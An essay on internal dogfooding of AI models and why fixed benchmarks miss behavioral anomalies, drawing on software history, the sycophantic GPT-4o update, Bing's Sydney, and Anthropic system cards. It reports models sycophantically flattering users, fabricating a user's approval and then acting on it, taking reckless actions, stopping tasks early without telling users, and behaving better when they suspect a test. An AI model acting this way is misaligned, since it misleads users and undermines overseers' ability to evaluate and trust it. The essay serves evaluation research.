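# Internal dogfooding as a way to find behavioral anomalies that benchmarks miss

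## What internal dogfooding is and which tests it runs beside

Internal dogfooding means that a company's employees use its unreleased product for their real work. At an AI company, they might write, program and look things up with a new chat model or coding assistant. The practice came from the wider software industry, which has relied on it since at least the 1980s. It matters for AI because a model can pass every test its makers wrote and still show a behavioral anomaly, which is a pattern of behavior they didn't intend and had no test for.

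### The practice in software

The phrase spread from Microsoft. Paul Maritz, a former executive there, tells the story in GeekWire's *Eat your own dog food*. Jim Harris, who ran Microsoft's sales to computer manufacturers, liked to ask after a presentation whether the dogs would eat the dog food, meaning whether anyone would want the product. Maritz later took over LAN Manager, a networking product with no customers, and emailed the team that if they had no users, they would have to use it themselves. The engineering leader Brian Valentine then set up an internal server named "dogfood", and people kept using the name.

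Some engineers practiced dogfooding before they had a word for it. Adam Moskowitz, writing for the computing association USENIX, recalled a software group in the late 1980s that required everyone, not only the developers, to run the newest version of its operating system. Moskowitz could not prove that the rule improved the software, but it led the group to tend to believe users who reported faults, usually because its members had already run into the same faults.

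The best-known case is Windows NT, which Microsoft released in 1993. *Climbing the Peak* (Zachary, 1993) describes a team of about 200 developers and testers whose leader, Dave Cutler, demanded a new build every morning. A small group assembled each build, a test version of the operating system, from everyone's latest changes, and Cutler wanted the programmers to use it for their own work that same day. According to *Programming Windows*, the lab that assembled the builds also began using NT to do so in March 1991.

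At night, the same team ran a quite different kind of test. Testers set 200 computers to tasks such as reading and writing separate files without pause until morning. Zachary noted that such stresses would rarely occur in the real world. On a great night, 2% of the machines failed. These tests are good at producing crashes but do little to show whether a person can get through a day's work. jmmv.dev's *Windows NT peeking into the cradle* (2023), a review of Zachary's later book on the project, argues that developers who do not regularly use their own system have little incentive to find and fix its awkward parts.

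Joel Spolsky, of the small firm Fog Creek Software, described a similar experience with CityDesk in *What is the Work of Dogs in this Country?* (2001). Going through the menus one at a time had missed faults that made the program useless for its purpose. When he used it as a customer would, he "found these showstoppers in a minute". Dogfooding can also test server products under real load. The engineers who ran Microsoft's website explained in Microsoft's *Why dogfood* that product teams could never recreate the site's traffic in an isolated lab. The engineers tried a new database feature in the lab first, then put it on four live systems and reported back while the product was still in testing.

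By 2006 dogfooding was common enough for Warren Harrison, the editor of the magazine IEEE Software, to question it. In *Eating Your Own Dog Food* (2006), he asked whether anyone should care that a company uses its own products. Dries Buytaert, who created the website software Drupal, discussed the column in *Excessive dogfooding and zealotism*, beginning with the usual argument for dogfooding. Developers who use their own product show that it works and that they trust it. They also run into its bugs themselves, so nobody has to report them, and they have a strong reason to fix them.

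Harrison's case against dogfooding, which Buytaert quoted at length, is that engineers who work only with their own company's tools tend to perpetuate the tools' bad features, because they might not know that another approach exists. New colleagues who do know come under pressure to agree that all other tools are inferior. Harrison remembered a manager at one such company boasting that nobody there had read anything in years except the firm's own confidential papers. If this is right, more dogfooding is not always better, because long experience with a tool can make its defects look normal.

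Other critics doubt that staff resemble customers. Kudrjavets, Thomas and Nagappan (2022), in *The Evolving Landscape of Software Performance Engineering*, drew on five years of work at a large online company. They found dogfooding valuable for catching obvious performance problems early but a poor guide to what an average user would experience, because engineers have better hardware, different patterns of use and unusual settings. Practitioners interviewed for *User Feedback in Continuous Software Engineering* (2024) were more positive, and thought that developers' knowledge of the field helped them understand how a user might experience the product. Both views can be true, because people who know the field can more easily recognize a wrong result but miss what would confuse a beginner.

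Figures on the defects that dogfooding misses are rare. Dunne and Malone, in *Social dogfood*, examined about 2,000 defects in a cloud system for messaging and online meetings over 22 months. Customers found 81% of the defects discovered after release, most of them ordinary functional faults. That figure gives little indication of how many faults staff had caught earlier, but it shows that plenty remained for customers to find.

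### How a chat model gets its behavior

A chat model's manner comes from its training, so programmers can't trace it to lines of code as they can most faults in ordinary software. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, outlines this training. Engineers start with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text, then train it on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Next they use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI uses separate signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answers, and agreement with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's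 behavior.

This is why each snapshot, a saved version of a model from one moment in its training, can behave differently from the last. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year. Each involved new training and often many small adjustments, which staff tested separately and then combined. Adjustments that look harmless separately may cause problems in combination. OpenAI suspects this happened in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

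Users never interact with a snapshot by itself, either. The company usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI changed both the model and the system prompt in the April update. For a chat model, then, a build is the exact combination of model, instructions, settings and software that a user runs, and employees don't always use the same build as the public. Even a single build can give different answers to the same question, which *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) lists among the special difficulties of dogfooding such systems, so an employee who sees an odd reply may not be able to reproduce it.

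### The stages of review at OpenAI

OpenAI published its list of review stages in May 2025, days after it withdrew the sycophantic update. Lambert, a researcher outside the company, called these stages standard practice and estimated that they produce hundreds of separate signals before a release. The table compares them with ordinary staff use, which OpenAI did not list. OpenAI described each stage in only a few lines, so some entries in the table, especially those on who judges, are inferred from the type of test.

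| Stage | Who supplies the prompts | Who or what judges the answers | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | The compilers of a dataset | A fixed scoring rule | A low score for mathematics, coding, chat, personality or general usefulness |
| Expert testing | Staff who specialize in model behavior | The same specialists | Conduct that feels unhelpful, disrespectful or contrary to the Model Spec |
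| Safety evaluations | Test writers, who mostly imitate malicious users | A standard that the company sets beforehand | Results below that standard |
| Red teaming | People inside and outside the company who attack the model | The attackers and the company | A successful attack or a newly discovered risk |
| Small A/B tests | A small number of real users | The same users, through ratings, choices and patterns of use | Worse overall figures than the old version |
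| Ordinary staff use | Employees, out of their own work | The same employees | Whatever spoils the work or strikes them as odd |

Offline evaluations are mostly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Lambert's example is GPQA, a collection of very hard science questions. Every snapshot is tested on the same tasks, so a drop in the score is easy to see. But a benchmark doesn't measure behavior that nobody thought to score. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it reviewed the April update, although its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

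Safety evaluations could block a launch, and at that time they dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, and checked whether potentially frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It measured invented facts and deception too, but more to track overall progress than to block a release. Red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, was for frontier models and risky new product features, so a routine personality change could reach the public without it.

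In an A/B test, some real users get the new version, and the company compares their responses with those of users on the old one. This is the only stage on the list in which people use the model for their own purposes. The company receives totals of thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. The users who tried the April update seemed to like it. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model does well on these totals, which don't distinguish approval of flattery from approval of a good answer.

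Staff who use a model for their own work have real purposes, like the users in an A/B test, and are free to describe a problem in words, like expert testers. Staff use can also begin earlier, as soon as a snapshot is good enough to work with and before any customer depends on it. Early access for customers is similar. According to Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026), a small group of customers tries a new model on real workloads a few days before release. OpenAI planned an optional "alpha" phase for interested users. These people are outside the company, and those who get only a few days have little time to discover what becomes irritating after a month.

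### Three kinds of internal use

People inside an AI company examine an unreleased model in at least three ways, and the word dogfooding can blur them.

Expert testers are the few staff whose job is to judge a model's behavior by talking with it. OpenAI informally calls their sessions "vibe checks", and described the testers as experienced model designers who know the Model Spec thoroughly and also rely on taste. They choose prompts to learn about the model, so they can cover many kinds of conversation in an afternoon. OpenAI reported that some of these specialists found the April update slightly "off". The episode is good evidence that expert judgment is useful, but much weaker evidence about what a whole workforce would have noticed.

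Staff testers are all the employees who use the unreleased model, whether or not testing is their job. An engineer who asks it to repair a program is focused on the repair and may not mention a small peculiarity. But the engineer also makes similar requests day after day, and so may see the model repeat a behavior that a specialist moving quickly between subjects would not.

Offline monitoring is automated review of stored usage records. Employees still supply the prompts, but software evaluates the records, and somebody has to decide what it should look for. According to notes Simon Willison published in July 2026, the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, gives new features to employees first and ships only those they keep using. Counting returning users is a sensible way to find out whether a feature is worth having, but it can't detect that someone kept using the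 feature while disliking how the model talked.

Some recent proposals apply the name "dogfooding" even more broadly. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* replaces informal internal testing with simulated users who have assigned characters and goals, and *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) turns conversations from automated tests into checks that engineers can repeat before each release. Both methods can be repeated at will, unlike office use, but they belong with automated tests because no employee's work depends on the conversation. Engineers can also use dogfooding, log searches and automated tests in sequence. After a colleague complains of a strange phrase, they can search the stored records to count how often it occurs, then write a test for it.

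## What staff notice and why fixed tests miss it

An engineer can write a test for a strange phrase only after somebody has noticed it. Until then, benchmarks and other fixed tests will usually miss it, because engineers choose the prompts and scoring rules in advance.

### Why fixed tests miss behavior

Even a test for a known problem covers only the forms of it that its writers thought of. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes sycophancy tests based on situations in which language models had failed before. Models had praised terrible business ideas, welcomed the theory that we all live in the Matrix, and invented errors in correct code because a user mistakenly asked them to fix it. Anthropic built five sets of prompts around cases like these. A model could pass all five and still open every reply by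 praising the question.

Fixed tests also tend to grade answers one at a time. Suppose a model uses the word "wedge" in one reply out of 20, where a careful writer would use it in one out of 200. No single reply is wrong, so a grader judging them separately has nothing to mark down. An employee who reads 60 replies a day will see the word about three times a day instead of once or twice a week, and will probably soon notice the overuse. Anthropic made a similar point about subtle biases, which can "look acceptable in isolation but reveal patterns when viewed collectively", and concluded that these biases need their own kind of assessment.

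Fixed tests can also be too short. The five sycophancy sets graded the model's reply to a single message, but some behavior appears only late in a long task. A model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, may fill up only after a long working session, so a one-message test can't show what the model does when little room is left. Longer tests help, but long sessions are hard to imitate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected partners could use, describes a 24-hour check that the company ran before most staff got the model for programming work. The automated tester was poor at imitating very long transcripts, and many of the worst behaviors were too rare to appear in a small number of them. The check missed the reckless actions that emerged later, when staff used the model under monitoring.

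Finally, the model may recognize the test. In one conversation, an AI posing as a user repeatedly stated a strong political opinion, then reversed it as soon as Sonnet 4.5 gave a nuanced reply. The third time, the model replied that people don't change their minds like this and added, "I think you're testing me". Anthropic found refusals or remarks of this kind in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated tests, especially where the scenario was odd by design. Anthropic then had a second model reject messages that looked obviously unrealistic. Signs of test awareness fell by about 25%, and misaligned behavior, meaning conduct contrary to the company's intentions, rose by about 5%. This small rise suggests that the less realistic tests had made the model look slightly better than it was.

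A model can also recognize that it is being tested without mentioning it in its output. To look for this in Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Researchers first removed conversations in which the scenario itself mentioned testing. They then applied the tool just before each reply, where the model often stores information about what it will write next, and counted descriptions such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation" as signs of awareness. They found evidence that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main behavioral test suite.

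The 29% appears to count whole conversations, each of which can contain many replies. Of individual replies, 7.6% showed awareness of a test, 9.4% were ambiguous and 83% showed no sign of it. The 7.6% is the better figure to compare with real work. As a control, the researchers examined 465 transcripts of internal programming sessions and found that seven of about 2,700 replies, or roughly 0.3%, showed awareness. By this measure, the model suspected a test about 25 times as often in the test suite as in internal use, although Anthropic cautioned that it might do so more often in real work with higher stakes than in these sessions.

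There is some evidence that suspecting a test changes a model's behavior. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, misaligned behavior rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse. It still behaved better than the two earlier models they compared it with. These results don't suggest that a model hides a favorite word when it suspects a test, so test recognition probably does little to explain why tests miss verbal tics. It matters more for conduct such as helping with a harmful request, where a model can easily guess which answer an examiner wants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a less powerful model released that June, reports that the model said it might be in a test in 6% of runs of its most realistic test, significantly more often than earlier models did.

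### What staff have reported

Anthropic gathers staff reports with little formal structure. Late in Sonnet 4.5's training, it gave snapshots of the model to a growing number of employees, asked them several times to report concerning or surprising behavior, and collected other comments through informal channels. This produced hundreds of observations. Its later system cards list the main themes under "reports from pilot use", and the card for Mythos Preview added a section of "Impressions" from people in many different jobs.

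Anthropic told readers to treat these impressions as illustrations, not as evidence for or against its formal tests. Each came from one person in one conversation and might not hold elsewhere. Some are second-hand, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to staff discussions of it on Slack and asked it to describe its own habits. Separate copies of the model gave consistent answers, but Anthropic warned that the model's accounts tend to be too neat. The catalog that follows is therefore good evidence of the kinds of things people notice but weak evidence of how common they are. It also comes from a single company, which decided what to publish.

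The model's summary of those discussions listed several verbal tics. Mythos Preview often used em dashes, "genuinely", "wedge", "belt and suspenders" and Commonwealth spellings. A word count could have caught most of these. Engineers wouldn't have to guess the words, because they could compare the frequency of every word in the new model's answers with its frequency in an older model's and look at the largest increases. But this would miss a tic that both models share. Anthropic called the em dashes and "genuinely" classic habits, so they would probably show up only in a comparison with human writing. A count also can't identify which of several hundred differences annoys anyone. People had to notice that themselves, as they did with the goblin habit that OpenAI later traced to its cause.

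Employees frequently complained that early versions of Mythos Preview wrote technical prose so dense and full of jargon that even experts struggled to follow it. Its notes in code mentioned details that other readers wouldn't have. Mythos Preview's own explanation was that it wrote for a reader who already had all the information it had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports the same complaint, and users also said that this model volunteered fewer explanations of what it was doing.

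The automated tests for Mythos Preview included a score for hard-to-follow private reasoning, but the published list has none for hard-to-follow answers. An AI judge would be poorly suited to scoring these because it reads the whole transcript, which gives it the context that a confused colleague lacks. A better test would show an answer to someone who missed the session and ask them what it meant. The right score would still be debatable, because some employees liked the density of the answers and compared it to working with a very competent peer.

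Mythos Preview also brought up Mark Fisher, a British cultural theorist, in several unrelated conversations about philosophy. When users asked about him, it gave replies such as "I was hoping you'd ask about Fisher." No ordinary test would catch this, because an answer about philosophy that mentions Fisher may be a good one. To notice the pattern, someone has to have several of these conversations or compare notes with a colleague who has. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel also kept coming up. His essay on what it is like to be a bat appeared in Anthropic's formal study of the model's preferences, and his name appeared in a study of its internal activity during discussions of consciousness. Old test records like these can help confirm a fixation once people suspect one.

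Other users found that the model looked for a place to end the conversation sooner than they expected, even when it seemed engaged with the subject. Anthropic saw something similar in an automated experiment that ran 200 conversations of 30 turns each between two copies of Mythos Preview. In 55% of them, the copies ended up in a coherent but circular discussion of being unable to end the conversation. The experiment is easy to repeat on other models, and Anthropic did so. But two copies with nothing to do have no particular reason to keep talking, whereas the employees complained that the model tried to finish when they still wanted to go on. To measure that, a test needs a person who wants to continue, or a convincing imitation of one.

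Staff also noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes spent what seemed like too much effort documenting the state of its work as its context window ran out, a habit they called "context anxiety." They had seen it in earlier models, and Anthropic heard about it again with Fable 5, along with reports that Fable 5 stopped complex tasks early for no clear reason. Most fixed tests are too short to reveal either problem. Engineers could test for the first by using stored sessions to measure how much of a model's output goes into notes as the window fills. Researchers found some support for the reports of early stopping in the model's internal activity, which in some cases represented fatigue or a limit on output length as the reason for stopping. The model mentioned neither to the user.

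Automated tests are best at catching references to requests that nobody made. Employees reported scattered cases with Mythos Preview. With Fable 5, they reported rare cases in which the model mistakenly treated a potentially risky action as requested or approved by a user. A transcript is enough to check for this, because it shows whether the user wrote the message. Anthropic's automated tests already scored invented input. Offline monitoring of the model behind Fable 5 also found a case in which it made up a user's message confirming a change to an experiment, then made the change. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 reports that this model was less likely to invent input than its predecessors.

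Some observations fit no obvious category. Mythos Preview can hand parts of a job to subagents, other AI agents that it directs, and Anthropic employees reported that it seemed disrespectful to the subagents. Its orders could be curt or "shouty", and it explained trivial things at length while leaving out context they needed. None of the published scores measures how a model treats its subagents. A test of the final result might catch the missing context, because that could spoil the work, but nobody would notice the tone without reading the orders. Anthropic thought the curt commands might simply be efficient and decided to keep watching.

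### Automated audits as an alternative

Fixed tests are easy to criticize, but AI companies no longer rely on them alone. They also run automated behavioral audits, in which one AI model holds many varied conversations with another and grades the other model's behavior. The case for using these audits instead of informal staff reports is fairly strong.

The audit of Mythos Preview started from a list of about 1,150 short scenario descriptions, most of them written by people. An AI investigator acts out each scenario. It can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tool results, and rewind the conversation to try something else. In a typical scenario, from the earlier audit of Sonnet 4.5, the instructions called for the investigator to use a programming tool to ask for chemistry advice and gradually reveal that it was for making methamphetamine. A separate judge model then scores what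 happened on several dozen qualities. Anthropic ran 2,300 of these investigations on each model it compared, and a single investigation could contain dozens of conversations.

This avoids several weaknesses of fixed tests. The conversations can run for many turns, and the investigator can follow up on a strange reply. Many of the scores measure qualities that once seemed to need a human judge, such as warmth, humor, sycophancy, and whether the model's character drifts in a very long conversation. Engineers can repeat the whole audit on each new snapshot, and Anthropic ran an enlarged version during its 24-hour check, before most employees had used the model for programming. Staff feedback takes longer and isn't repeatable. Audits also cover situations that rarely come up when employees use the model at work, such as a user who is losing touch with reality.

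Companies can also use audits to compare their models with other companies' models. Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool, runs a similar audit with a smaller public set of scenarios. To compare Mythos Preview with other developers' models, Anthropic ran 362 Petri investigations on each model and averaged the scores of judges from three companies. Office use doesn't allow this kind of comparison because employees don't normally do the same work with every competitor's product.

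Audits are also growing and improving. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 used about 400 scenario descriptions, and the audit of Fable 5 nine months later used about 1,450. When Anthropic tried Mythos Preview as the investigator, it drew out surprising and concerning behavior far more effectively than earlier models had, and in more realistic scenarios. If audits keep improving, a limitation found in one year's audits may not apply to the next year's.

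Employees described Sonnet 5 as preachy, and the audit found a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Employees also found the model cooler than its predecessor in personal conversations, and the audit found no gain in warmth. They noticed brief "glitchy" passages in which the model switched languages, and a separate automated review of training records found a huge increase in such passages in the model's private reasoning. Automated methods therefore picked up at least part of each complaint. Anthropic added that none of the staff feedback was entirely new compared with past models, and that some of it disagreed with more precise measurements. In those cases, staff may have generalized from a few memorable examples, or the measurement may have covered something narrower than their complaint.

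A comparison like this still favors the audit, because preachiness and warmth were already on its list. It is harder to find something nobody has named. Anthropic tried this with Sonnet 4.5 in 30 open-ended investigations, telling the investigator only to look for concerning or surprising behavior. The investigator took 85 or more actions in half of them, yet most reported nothing. The rest turned up instructions for making thermite, an incendiary with common industrial uses, and computer code that could serve either attackers or defenders. Safety researchers worry about such things, but nothing in the published results resembles a favorite word or a habit of ending conversations early. The experiment was small and used an investigator that newer models have since surpassed, so it is a weak guide to what an open-ended audit would find today.

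Imitating users may be a more lasting problem. Anthropic took real programming sessions by its staff, summarized what each person had written, and had a model turn the summaries back into full messages. The same model then tried to tell the real messages from the imitations. More capable models were better at spotting the imitations, and this ability was improving faster than their ability to write convincing ones. If that continues, models under test may get better at recognizing simulated users even as the imitations improve.

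An audit also cannot show how often the public will encounter a behavior. The judge for Fable 5 scored every transcript on every quality it could apply, so a conversation about personal finance also received scores for sexual content and political propaganda. Anthropic noted that the scores depend on the mix of scenarios as much as on the model, and are useful mainly for comparing one model with another. A fault that two models share equally would not stand out in such a comparison, but an employee can find it irritating without comparing models.

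Staff use also provides material for the audit. In some of the scenarios for Mythos Preview, the investigator continued real sessions in which the model under test or its predecessor had acted destructively or recklessly. Others could include copies of Anthropic's own code. This makes the tests more realistic, but it ties them to faults that have already appeared. Anthropic acknowledged that a new model that behaved just as badly in different situations would look better than it was. Employees who give the new model work that its predecessors couldn't do are among the most likely to encounter those situations.

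## Choosing who uses the model and for what

Employees can find only the faults that their own requests trigger, so an AI company that relies on its staff to test a model needs to know how closely their use resembles the public's. Published figures suggest that the two differ a great deal, most of all in what people use the model for.

### What the public asks for

The most detailed usage figures come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations on personal accounts. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Over the whole period, requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of messages and computer programming only 4.2%.

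Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of the sampled ChatGPT messages. ChatGPT was receiving about 2.6 billion messages a day by the end of the study, so that share comes to roughly 50 million a day. The true share may be higher, because the sample left out deleted conversations and users who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. People may be more likely to delete a conversation or refuse training when the subject is private.

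*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people asked for personal guidance in about 6% of conversations on the company's chat service. Anthropic defined this as asking what to do in one's own life, including questions about health, careers and money. Relationships accounted for 12% of these conversations, or about 0.7% of the total. Estimates of how often people seek "personal advice" therefore depend heavily on how researchers define it.

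ChatGPT now has more than a billion users, and as a group they also differ from staff in age and language. In the 2025 study, which excluded anyone under 18, people aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages from users who gave their age. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 now send a growing share of messages in nearly every country. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. An American company's staff presumably work mostly in English, so they would rarely see a fault that appears only in Arabic.

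The time of use matters too, because it can indicate the user's state of mind. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more often for emotional support and medical information. Requests for advice about sleep peaked at around 5 a.m. Someone who can't sleep may read a reply quite differently from an employee testing a model during the workday.

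### What staff ask for

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) compared how OpenAI's employees and customers used ChatGPT and Codex, a tool that does programming and other work for the user. In June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) that employees received from the two products. For people with personal accounts, the share was 16.5%, and fewer than 1% of them had used Codex in the previous four weeks.

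These percentages exaggerate the difference. An agent that rewrites a program produces far more text than a chatbot answering a question about a rash, so employees could have many short personal conversations that hardly affect the total. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports a lower share, a little over 85%, when averaged over employees so that heavy users count no more than others. The public figures come from OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026 and excludes Codex and business accounts. OpenAI warns that these data probably understate technical use. None of these figures shows how often employees ask for personal advice.

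Employees also use the tools with more skill. Nearly 29% of OpenAI's staff had five or more Codex agents running at once at some point in one week, while about 64% of Codex users with personal accounts never ran two. Johnston and colleagues point out that staff know the newest models well, can use them without limits, and share tips. They call this use unrepresentative of a typical organization today but think it may show how others will work later. If they are right, staff are well placed to find faults that customers will meet later but may miss some that customers meet now.

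Anthropic's staff show a similar pattern, though the evidence is older and weaker. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and 55% said they used Claude every day to fix errors in code. The answers were not anonymous, and keen users were probably more likely to reply.

OpenAI acknowledged a gap of this kind after it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025. It wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which had not been "a primary focus". Besides flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A model has little opportunity to do any of this when an engineer asks it to fix a program. OpenAI didn't say what its wider staff had used the update for, so their choice of tasks may or may not explain why OpenAI missed the problem.

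### Google Buzz

In February 2010 Google added a social network called Buzz to its email service, Gmail. Buzz automatically listed the people each user followed and was followed by, and made these lists public by default. According to TechRadar's *Google apologises for major Buzz issues*, this angered users more than any of the product's other problems. CircleID's *Google Buzzkill* quotes the writer Evgeny Morozov, who suggested that an authoritarian government could search the lists for political activists' unknown connections.

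Google had tested Buzz on about 20,000 employees. Product manager Todd Jackson admitted to the BBC that this was not the same as testing it on ordinary Gmail users. ITPro's *Google admits Buzz flaws, but says no one was hurt* reported that the company had skipped its usual "Trusted Tester" network of employees' friends and families. Jackson apologized, while chief executive Eric Schmidt stressed that nobody had been harmed. Another executive, Bradley Horowitz, said in eWeek's *Google Buzz privacy backlash not anticipated Google says* that he would not have predicted the outcome. Within days Jackson conceded that employee testing had been insufficient, and GigaLaw's *Feedback May Prompt More Google Buzz Changes* (2010) reported that Google was considering changes to how it tested new features.

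This was already a large test, so adding another 20,000 employees would probably have achieved little. It probably missed the problem because people who try a social network inside their company mostly connect with colleagues, and those connections aren't secret. A journalist with a confidential source would have seen the danger as soon as the list appeared. The Trusted Testers might have seen it too, since they had private lives outside Google, but employees' friends and families aren't representative of the public either.

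### Bing chat

In February 2023, Microsoft released a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI technology. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for more than two hours. It called itself Sydney, said it loved him and insisted he was unhappily married. Other testers had hostile conversations with it. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) describes one in which the chatbot insulted an Associated Press reporter's appearance and compared him to Hitler.

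Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reviews the first week of the chatbot's preview, which was open to selected users in more than 169 countries. Sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies in a tone its designers hadn't intended. Long sessions seemed to confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft also admitted that it hadn't fully envisioned people using the chatbot for "social entertainment".

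Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the company hadn't expected people to hold hours-long personal conversations with the chatbot. NPR's broadcast, carried by WFAE (2023), added that nobody had done so during development. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, said that most conversations in testing had been shorter and more focused than Roose's. In The Irish Times' *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), Scott described this kind of chatbot behavior as "impossible to discover in the lab".

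That is hard to accept, because one employee could have asked the chatbot 15 questions, or had a conversation as long as Roose's, in an afternoon. Microsoft hadn't thought to try it. Mehdi made the more reasonable point that a company can find only so much in a lab before it has to test with customers.

Microsoft had tested with customers long before, starting in India in late 2020 with a chat feature code-named Sydney. On November 23, 2022, a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had become rude and told him he was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the posted replies were genuine, but found that they resembled those of February. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, saw the same misbehavior in both. One researcher who read the thread thought the Microsoft representative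 who answered had no idea what was going on.

Microsoft said the Indian tests used earlier models and that their lessons had informed the new Bing. Even so, an outside pilot seems to have produced a clear warning that never reached anyone who could act on it. Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* reports that after the February complaints, Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day.

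### How the mix of tasks hides a fault

How often staff encounter a fault depends on what they use the model for. Suppose a model has a fault in 5% of conversations about personal advice and nowhere else. If such conversations make up 0.2% of staff use, the fault appears in 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001 of staff conversations, or one in 10,000. If they make up 2% of public use, it appears in one in 1,000 public conversations. The 2% is close to the ChatGPT figure for relationships and personal reflection, but the 0.2% is only an assumption.

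If a fault occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, employees would encounter it about five times in 50,000 conversations. It would probably happen to five different people, and each might dismiss it as a one-off. If the public then had 50 million conversations a day, it would happen about 5,000 times a day.

Engineers can partly correct for the difference by reweighting, a method that pollsters use when their sample contains too few people of some kind. They sort staff conversations by task, measure how often the fault occurs in each, and combine the results in the proportions of public use:

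estimated public rate = sum over all tasks of (task's share of public use × fault rate among staff for that task)

Suppose staff have 10,000 conversations, 20 of them about personal advice, and one of those 20 shows the fault. The fault rate for that task is 5%. Multiplying it by the task's 2% share of public use gives the correct public rate of one in 1,000. This in effect counts each staff conversation about personal advice ten times, because the task is ten times as common among the public as among staff.

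The estimate is fragile because it depends so heavily on 20 conversations. A second faulty conversation would double it, and about a third of the time the 20 would include no faulty ones by chance, making the estimate zero.

Reweighting can't help with a kind of conversation that staff never have, because there is no observed fault rate to reweight. An analyst could borrow the rate from a similar task, but that estimate can be far off. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of its guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. If an analyst had no conversations about spirituality and assumed the overall rate, the true rate would have been about four times the estimate.

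Conversations on the same topic can also differ in whether users push back. The sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't, and pushback was most common in conversations about relationships. An employee who asks a test question about a quarrel and accepts the answer will see less sycophancy than someone in the middle of a real quarrel. Engineers could weight for pushback as well as topic, but each added distinction leaves fewer conversations in each group. Reweighting also works only for faults that somebody has already noticed and can count.

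### Ways to fill the gaps

A company needs new conversations to learn about uses of the model that differ from its staff's. The table compares six ways to get them. Its entries are judgments, based partly on the cases above.

| Remedy | What it adds | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned tasks | Chosen topics and very long sessions | Staff time and some loss of privacy | Uses that nobody thought to assign |
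| Non-technical staff | Other professions and less knowledge of code | Training and support | Life outside work |
| Recruited panels | Chosen ages, languages and backgrounds | Pay, recruitment and the risk of leaks | How people behave when they aren't being paid to test |
| Outside pilots | Real needs in ordinary settings | Possible harm to real users | Faults that users don't report or that nobody follows up |
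| Opt-in alpha groups | Users who want to give detailed comments | Staff to read and sort the comments | Casual, new and reluctant users |
| Simulated users | Any number of repeatable conversations | Computing and the writing of scenarios | Needs and reactions that the imitation lacks |

When a company knows that its employees rarely use the model for some purpose, the easiest fix is to assign them tasks of that kind. A manager could ask 20 employees each to spend an hour discussing a real decision with the model, and to disagree with it at least twice. Candor is harder to get, because few people will describe their marriage to a system whose records their colleagues may read. Testers could invent a problem instead, but they would have less at stake in the answer.

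Recruiting testers from other departments may broaden the range of tasks less than expected. At OpenAI, the legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20% of the text they got from AI, and within another month about 75%, while the company ran a campaign of training sessions. At Anthropic, debugging made up 51.5% of non-technical employees' use of Claude Code, though that figure excludes their use of the ordinary chat service. Still, a lawyer who tests a model won't necessarily ask it about law, let alone about a specific area such as divorce. It is safer to choose testers by the tasks they bring than by their job titles.

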